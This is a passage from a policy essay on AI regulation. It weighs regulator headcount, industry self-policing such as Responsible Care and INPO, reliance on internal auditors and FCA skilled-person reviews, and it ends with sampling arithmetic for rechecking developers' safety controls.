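The best-known figures used to argue against hiring more regulators come from a 2012 speech by Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England, published in the BIS collection of central bankers' speeches. Britain had one financial regulator for roughly every 11,000 people working in finance in 1980, and one for every 300 by 2011. Over the same period, the industry got into the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

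The later figure dates from after the crisis peaked in 2008, so it does not show how many regulators there were beforehand. The general point still holds, because Britain's regulator already had well over 2,000 staff before the crisis, compared with fewer than 80 supervisors in 1979.

The figures also count different staff before and after 1997. Before then, they cover the Bank of England's banking supervisors and the staff of a body that oversaw investment firms. Afterward, they cover everyone at the Financial Services Authority, which took over many other duties, so some of the apparent growth comes from counting more kinds of regulator. Finance also changed far more than its number of employees suggests, since a trader with a computer could take risks in 2007 that a whole department could not have taken in 1980.

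In the speech's American figures, the ratio of regulators to banks rose much faster than the number of regulators. In 1935 there was one federal regulator for every three banks, and by about 2011 there were three for every bank, a ninefold increase. But the number of regulators only quadrupled, from 4,500 to 18,500. The rest of the change came from the number of banks falling from roughly 13,500 to 6,200, and many of the remaining banks were far larger than before.

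A rise in the number of regulators before a crisis does not show that they were useless, since the crisis might have been worse without them. The thrift study is much better evidence on that question because it has a comparison group. Haldane and Madouros made a more interesting argument about how the extra regulators spent their time. The international agreement on bank capital grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004 and 616 in 2010. They thought that supervisors who had to monitor many small risks under detailed rules might have overlooked the few that could cause a bank to fail.

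One study compared capital measures at about 100 of the world's largest banks. The official measure, which adjusts for the riskiness of each asset and can involve millions of calculations, did not differ significantly between banks that failed and banks that survived. A much simpler ratio of capital to total assets was, on average, 1.2 percentage points lower in the banks that failed. The official measure did better among thousands of smaller American banks, so a simple rule isn't always superior, but it seems to have been most useful where the banks were hardest to understand.

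Haldane and Madouros wanted fewer and much more experienced supervisors, with a shorter rulebook and more room for judgement. They pointed out that a full financial cycle may last 20 to 30 years, longer than most supervisors stay in the job, and that rapid hiring could lower the average level of experience. The advice is hard to apply to AI because nobody has 20 years' experience of frontier models. An AI agency could still prefer ten people who have tested models for dangerous capabilities themselves to 40 who have only handled paperwork.

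### When numbers matter most

These cases disagree less than they seem to, because a regulator prevents harm only when several things go right in a row. Roughly,

faults repaired = faults present × share examined × share recognised × share of those repaired.

Suppose developers have 100 dangerous faults a year. Officials examine 20% of them, recognise half of those, and get a fifth of the recognised faults repaired, which makes 2 repairs. Twice as many officials might examine 40% and get 4 repaired. The original staff would get 9 repaired if they had the power and the will to get 90% of the recognised faults fixed.

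If the officials examined only 2% of the faults, however, even a 90% repair rate would produce less than one repair a year, and hiring would be the first priority. The Dallas office was in that position, with two people for almost 500 thrifts. Its case also shows that the formula overestimates what a tiny regulator can achieve, because the number of faults increases when companies realise that nobody is looking.

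In Gujarat, extra inspections raised the share of factories examined much more than the share of serious polluters examined. Officials at the FAA and the Federal Reserve recognised some of the important problems but did not insist on fixing them. More staff would have helped a little in each place, but better information or firmer managers would probably have helped more.

The American unit that tests AI models has few staff and no authority to order developers to fix faults. Hiring alone would mostly help it find more faults that developers could shoose whether to fix. The EU's AI Office has that authority but few people who can recognise a fault, so another 50 good engineers could help it a great deal.

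Outsiders could tell what a supervisor lacks if it published how many serious faults it had found, how many were still unfixed and for how long. A long list of old, unfixed faults, like Silicon Valley Bank's, points to a lack of power or will. If accidents keep happening in places no official had checked, the supervisor needs more people, or better judgement about where to send them.

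## Do company safeguards work without a strong regulator behind them?

Company safeguards can save a regulator work, but they may work well only because a regulator might check them. In the 1990s, the American chemical industry policed itself without penalties, while American nuclear operators policed themselves under a regulator that could close their plants, and the results were quite different.

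### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

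The programme contained more than 100 management practices. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes them as standards for companies' actions rather than their results. For example, a member had to keep reducing its waste but chose the amount, and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

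King and Lenox tested the programme using the toxic emissions reports that factories had to file. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of those firms took part in 1990, but they were large, and participants owned about a third of the facilities.

A pound of arsenic is far more dangerous than a pound of rubbing alcohol, so the researchers weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. They based the weights on the size of spill that requires emergency action, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for the alcohol. One pound of arsenic therefore counted as much as 5,000 pounds of alcohol. They then worked out what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each one on

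relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions.

Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of the programme. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and in the main comparisons they improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, but that test relied on only the few firms that joined or left during the period. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up members' progress, rather than that it made them worse.

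Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same period. Anyone who looked only at the members would have seen a large improvement and probably called the programme a success. Supporters of the White House accord could make the same mistake in a few years if models become safer for unrelated reasons.

King and Lenox suggest that a company with a poor record could join to look like the better members. Once outsiders had trouble telling members apart, the company had less reason to spend money on improving. The accord, which does not require signatories to publish anything, could have a similar effect.

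The study measured only emissions, so it could have missed other benefits. Responsible Care may have prevented accidents or improved emergency planning. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were compared with non-members.

Most of the other research reaches similar conclusions. Cunningham's *Policing Pollution* (1994) identified similar weaknesses and argued for a different approach to regulating the industry. Lenox's *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (2004) drew on several follow-up studies and added the problem of free riding, in which a company benefits from the industry's better reputation without contributing to it. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure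 from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation. The more successful programmes often also have third parties check compliance. Much of this work comes from the same small group of researchers, so it provides less independent confirmation than the number of papers suggests.

The industry's spokesman disputed the criticism in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). He said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification. These changes may well have improved Responsible Care, but they are hardly a defence of the version that King and Lenox studied.

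### How nuclear operators inspect one another

After an accident damaged a reactor's fuel at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). All 22 companies licensed to build or run commercial nuclear plants in the United States belong to it. INPO describes its own methods in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which it wrote jointly with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator.

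An INPO team visits each plant about every two years. Larger reviews involve 18 to 25 experts, some on loan from other operators. The team examines maintenance, training and managers' attitudes, and watches the crew handle a simulated emergency. INPO gives the plant a score from 1 to 5, tells the company's chief executive the result in person, and later checks that the company has made the repairs.

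The public does not see the scores, but other chief executives have put pressure on weak performers. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the executives had to attend a meeting about the plant evaluations. Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors in Michigan but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

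Insurance makes the pressure stronger. INPO sends its reports to the operators' mutual insurer, and the results affect what each member pays. Devanney argues in *Why is INPO far more effective* that American nuclear liability law made the operators insurers of one another, so each had a direct interest in how the others ran their plants.

Mutual insurance would raise the value of the hypothetical $2 million sandbox, which was worth only $1 million to a developer acting alone. Suppose six developers insure one another, and an accident at any of them would cost each of the six $100 million. The sandbox is then worth $6 million to the group, so the other five have good reason to insist on it. Their insurer could enforce this by charging a developer without a sandbox more than $1 million in extra premium.

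If a nuclear operator ignores INPO, the institute's chief executive takes the matter to the operator's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. If that fails, INPO can suspend the company, and Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

### The regulator behind INPO

The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating reactor, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). They work at the plant full time and can go anywhere in it. *NRC Modernization is a Welcomed Change*, from the industry's trade body, NEI, calls this requirement unique to the United States. The NRC can also shut a plant down.

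INPO's private system connects to that power. Joseph Rees, who wrote a detailed study of INPO, called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO's staff discover that a company has broken federal rules, they tell the company to report it. If the company doesn't, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC inspected the plant and ordered a shutdown.

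People disagree about how much credit INPO and the NRC each deserve for safer nuclear plants. Devanney considers INPO's experienced operators far better inspectors than the NRC's officials. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits both, along with the operators' own safety culture. INPO writes that it "does not supplant" the regulator. INPO has always worked alongside the NRC, so its record can't show how well it would do alone.

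A partial test of this question has begun in US nuclear power. In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) voted for changes that, with others made or proposed since 2025, cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* cites the plants' improved performance since 2000. By 2028 operators will also run their own security drills while the NRC observes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Nilsen, in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reported for CNN that the cuts would allow more self-policing. In September a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) questioned whether the NRC had properly evaluated the combined effect of its reforms.

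The NRC kept a separate inspection of how well plants find and fix their own problems. Obadina and Siwy, in *Inspection Procedure Changes*, show that it will take place every three years, with two inspectors instead of four, and average 35 hours a year. This is probably among the last inspections a regulator should give up, because the case for doing less of everything else depends on its results. If the plants stay safe for several years, that will be evidence that a strong industry body lets a regulator do less. But the resident inspectors are staying, so it won't show what happens without a regulator.

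### Would the nuclear model suit AI?

| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies in the scheme | About 180 | 22 | 6 signatories of the accord |
| Does one company's accident hurt the others? | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation and insurance | Probably, but they may also win its customers |
| How similar are their operations? | Not very | Very | Fairly, but they keep their methods secret |
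| Who checks? | Each company checks itself | INPO and the NRC | An auditor the company chooses |
| Who can force a company to act? | Nobody, under the programme | The NRC | In the United States, no regulator with a settled procedure |

The small number of AI developers is an advantage because six chief executives can easily keep track of one another. But it also makes expulsion a weak threat. If a group of six expels its worst member, it loses a sixth of its membership and its oversight of the company it most needed to watch.

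AI developers share a reputation to some extent. A catastrophe at one could bring strict laws for all, and OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. But a developer can gain from a rival's trouble, because customers can switch to another model in an afternoon. King and Lenox point out that government regulation reduced competition between nuclear companies, which made it easier for them to help one another.

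Secrecy is probably the greatest practical obstacle. INPO expected operators to lend it about 650 people for short assignments in 2025, but OpenAI would be unlikely to let Anthropic's engineers spend two weeks reading its training records. Sandboxes and alarms would be a better place to start, since a developer reveals little by showing a competitor how it isolates a network. King and Lenox add that competition law often limits the penalties companies can impose on one another, so punishment might have to come from an insurer or the government.

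AI developers could easily afford an institute like INPO. INPO has about 375 staff, including people on loan, and a budget of about $110 million, or roughly 17 people and $5 million for each member. At the same rate, an institute for six developers would cost $30 million a year and have about 100 people, at least twice the likely staff of CAISSI. It would still need a regulator to call when a member refused to listen.

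### Bank supervisors who trust the bank's auditors

A regulator can also save work by relying on a company's internal auditors. American bank supervisors are doing more of this while their own staff shrinks.

When examiners at the Federal Reserve find a serious fault at a bank, they can issue a "matter requiring attention", a confidential instruction to fix it. In April, Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told examiners not to retest a repair that the bank's internal auditors have checked. Examiners must assess the auditors' work and, if it is satisfactory, rely on it. They can run their own tests if the bank has no internal audit team, if supervisors have found the team ineffective, or if the auditors haven't checked the repair. The October 2025 version made an exception only for auditors rated unsatisfactory, so the April version is somewhat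 more careful.

Examiners also may not keep a case open to see whether the repair lasts. If it fails later, they must issue a new instruction or take stronger action. This approach is tolerable for a badly kept loan file but much riskier for a sandbox that leaks again.

The policy has a sensible purpose, because an examiner who repeats good work has less time to look for more serious problems. Free Malaysia Today's *US Fed official defends easing of bank oversight as concerns mount* (2025) quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying the new approach was "not about narrowing our focus – it is about sharpening it". Regulators argue that examiners had become too preoccupied with processes and minor issues, according to Reuters' *How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*.

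Barr (2025), a Federal Reserve governor, disagrees in *The Case for Strong, Effective Banking Supervision*, warning that a bank's auditors would "essentially displace" the examiners' own checks. He also criticised plans to cut the staff of the Federal Reserve Board's supervision division by 30% by the end of 2026, when other bank regulators were also shrinking. In *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, *Risk.net* reported similar worries from regulators and risk managers, including that the bank's business units might put more pressure on its auditors. An internal auditor who expects an examiner to retest a fix can tell an impatient manager that hiding a fault is pointless, but can't make that argument if no examiner will check.

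Barr cited a precedent at the Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Its inspector general studied 22 of the 78 serious findings that officials had closed between January 2015 and October 2017. FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA's Adoption of Clear Guidance* (2018) gives the results:

- In nine cases, the examiners' files cited tests by the company's internal auditors and showed none by the examiners.
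- In 11 cases, the files did not specifically identify tests by anyone.
- In two cases, the examiners had done some testing themselves.

Examiners had made some independent assessment in nearly all the cases, even if only by reading the auditors' paperwork critically. The inspector general reviewed how officials closed the findings but not whether the repairs later failed, so the review is evidence that the check was weak, not that it led to harm. The agency had also never required its examiners to judge whether the internal auditors were good overall. The Federal Reserve does require that, which makes its policy easier to defend.

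The first results are hard to interpret. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Governor Decries Bank Deregulation and Weakened Supervision*, Barr said in 2026 that supervisory findings known as "matters requiring attention" had fallen to about half their 2024 level at the largest banks, and that the share of large banks rated well managed had doubled. The banks may have improved, but the Federal Reserve had also made it harder to issue these findings and easier to earn a good rating, so the numbers would have moved this way even if the banks had not changed.

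An AI supervisor couldn't copy the policy yet, because it is unclear which developers have internal auditors who examine AI safety. If developers hire such auditors, officials will have to judge, before relying on them, whether they can recognise an unsafe sandbox.

### Ordering a report at the company's expense

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can use outside expertise in a more targeted way. If it has a concern about a financial firm, it can require a review by an outside expert, known as a skilled person. The FCA sets the scope and the firm pays.

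The FCA ordered 31 skilled person reviews in 2025/26, carried out by people it did not have to employ. Twelve were on financial crime and eight on controls and risk management. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* puts the total cost of the 19 reviews completed that year at £47.6 million, or about £2.5 million each.

This would suit a small AI regulator. Suppose an official hears that a developer's hacking tests run on another company's network and that nobody has checked the connection. The official could order a review of that question, and the developer couldn't narrow it to a more comfortable one. A frontier developer could easily afford a bill of £2.5 million.

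The weakness is that the regulator has to suspect something before a skilled person can investigate it. For months, neither of the two companies involved noticed the misunderstanding that had left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, so an official might not have known to ask about it.

The firm under review also usually picks the expert. It did so in 26 of the 31 cases, and in all eight reviews ordered between April and June 2026. The FCA has to approve the choice, as its *Skilled person reviews* explains, and can instead hire the expert directly. Auditors in Gujarat became far more truthful under a system in which factories no longer chose or paid them, so an AI regulator should probably appoint the expert itself whenever it suspects the developer of hiding something.

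### What the regulator has to keep

A regulator can hand over most of the work of checking, but it needs to keep four powers:

- **Choosing the assessor, or rejecting the company's choice.** Otherwise a developer can look for a lenient one. For internal auditors, whom the company has to employ, the equivalent is the power to declare the team inadequate and stop relying on it.
- **Rechecking a sample.** Assessors should not know in advance which pieces of work officials will repeat. The inspections of audit firms that followed the Enron scandal work on this principle.
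- **Receiving bad news directly.** INPO has to make sure that the NRC hears about violations. An AI auditor, or an engineer whose managers ignore an alarm, needs a similar route that does not pass through the company's executives.
- **Ordering a halt.** A regulator that learns of a leaking sandbox can do little good if the company may carry on testing while they discuss it.

A small regulator saves the most staff by rechecking only a sample of controls. Suppose that assessors certify 200 important controls a year at the frontier developers, and that rechecking one takes four staff-weeks. Rechecking them all would take 800 staff-weeks, or about 18 people working 44 weeks a year. If the agency gives each control a 10% chance of a recheck, it will recheck about 20 a year and need only two people.

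How much protection this gives depends on how many of the certificates are wrong. The chance that the agency catches at least one of them is

1 − (1 − recheck rate × chance of recognising the fault)^(number of wrong certificates).

| Wrong certificates | Chance of catching at least one, if rechecks never miss a fault | The same, if rechecks miss half the faults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 41% | 23% |
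| 10 | 65% | 40% |
| 20 | 88% | 64% |

A 10% sample is therefore quite good at exposing a habitually careless assessor, particularly over several years, but it will miss a single bad certificate nine times out of ten, even if the officials are excellent. That may be acceptable for most controls, but a single failure in the controls that keep a model with dangerous hacking or biological abilities away from the internet could be enough to cause serious harm.

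The agency could recheck those controls every time. If 12 of the 200 are that important, it would repeat all 12 and a tenth of the rest, or about 31. That would take 124 staff-weeks, so the agency would need three people instead of two. These figures are invented, and they leave out the lawyers, managers and technical staff who would handle reports and decide what to do. They also assume that officials know which 12 controls matter most, a judgment officials can't leave to the developers.

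The agency would also need help if a recheck found that an assessor had certified a leaking sandbox, because it would then want to re-examine everything else that assessor had approved. Re-examining 50 certificates would take 200 staff-weeks, and three people can supply only 132 in a year. The agency could order skilled-person reviews at the developers' expense and stop the riskiest tests until the results came in, but only if the law had already given it both powers.
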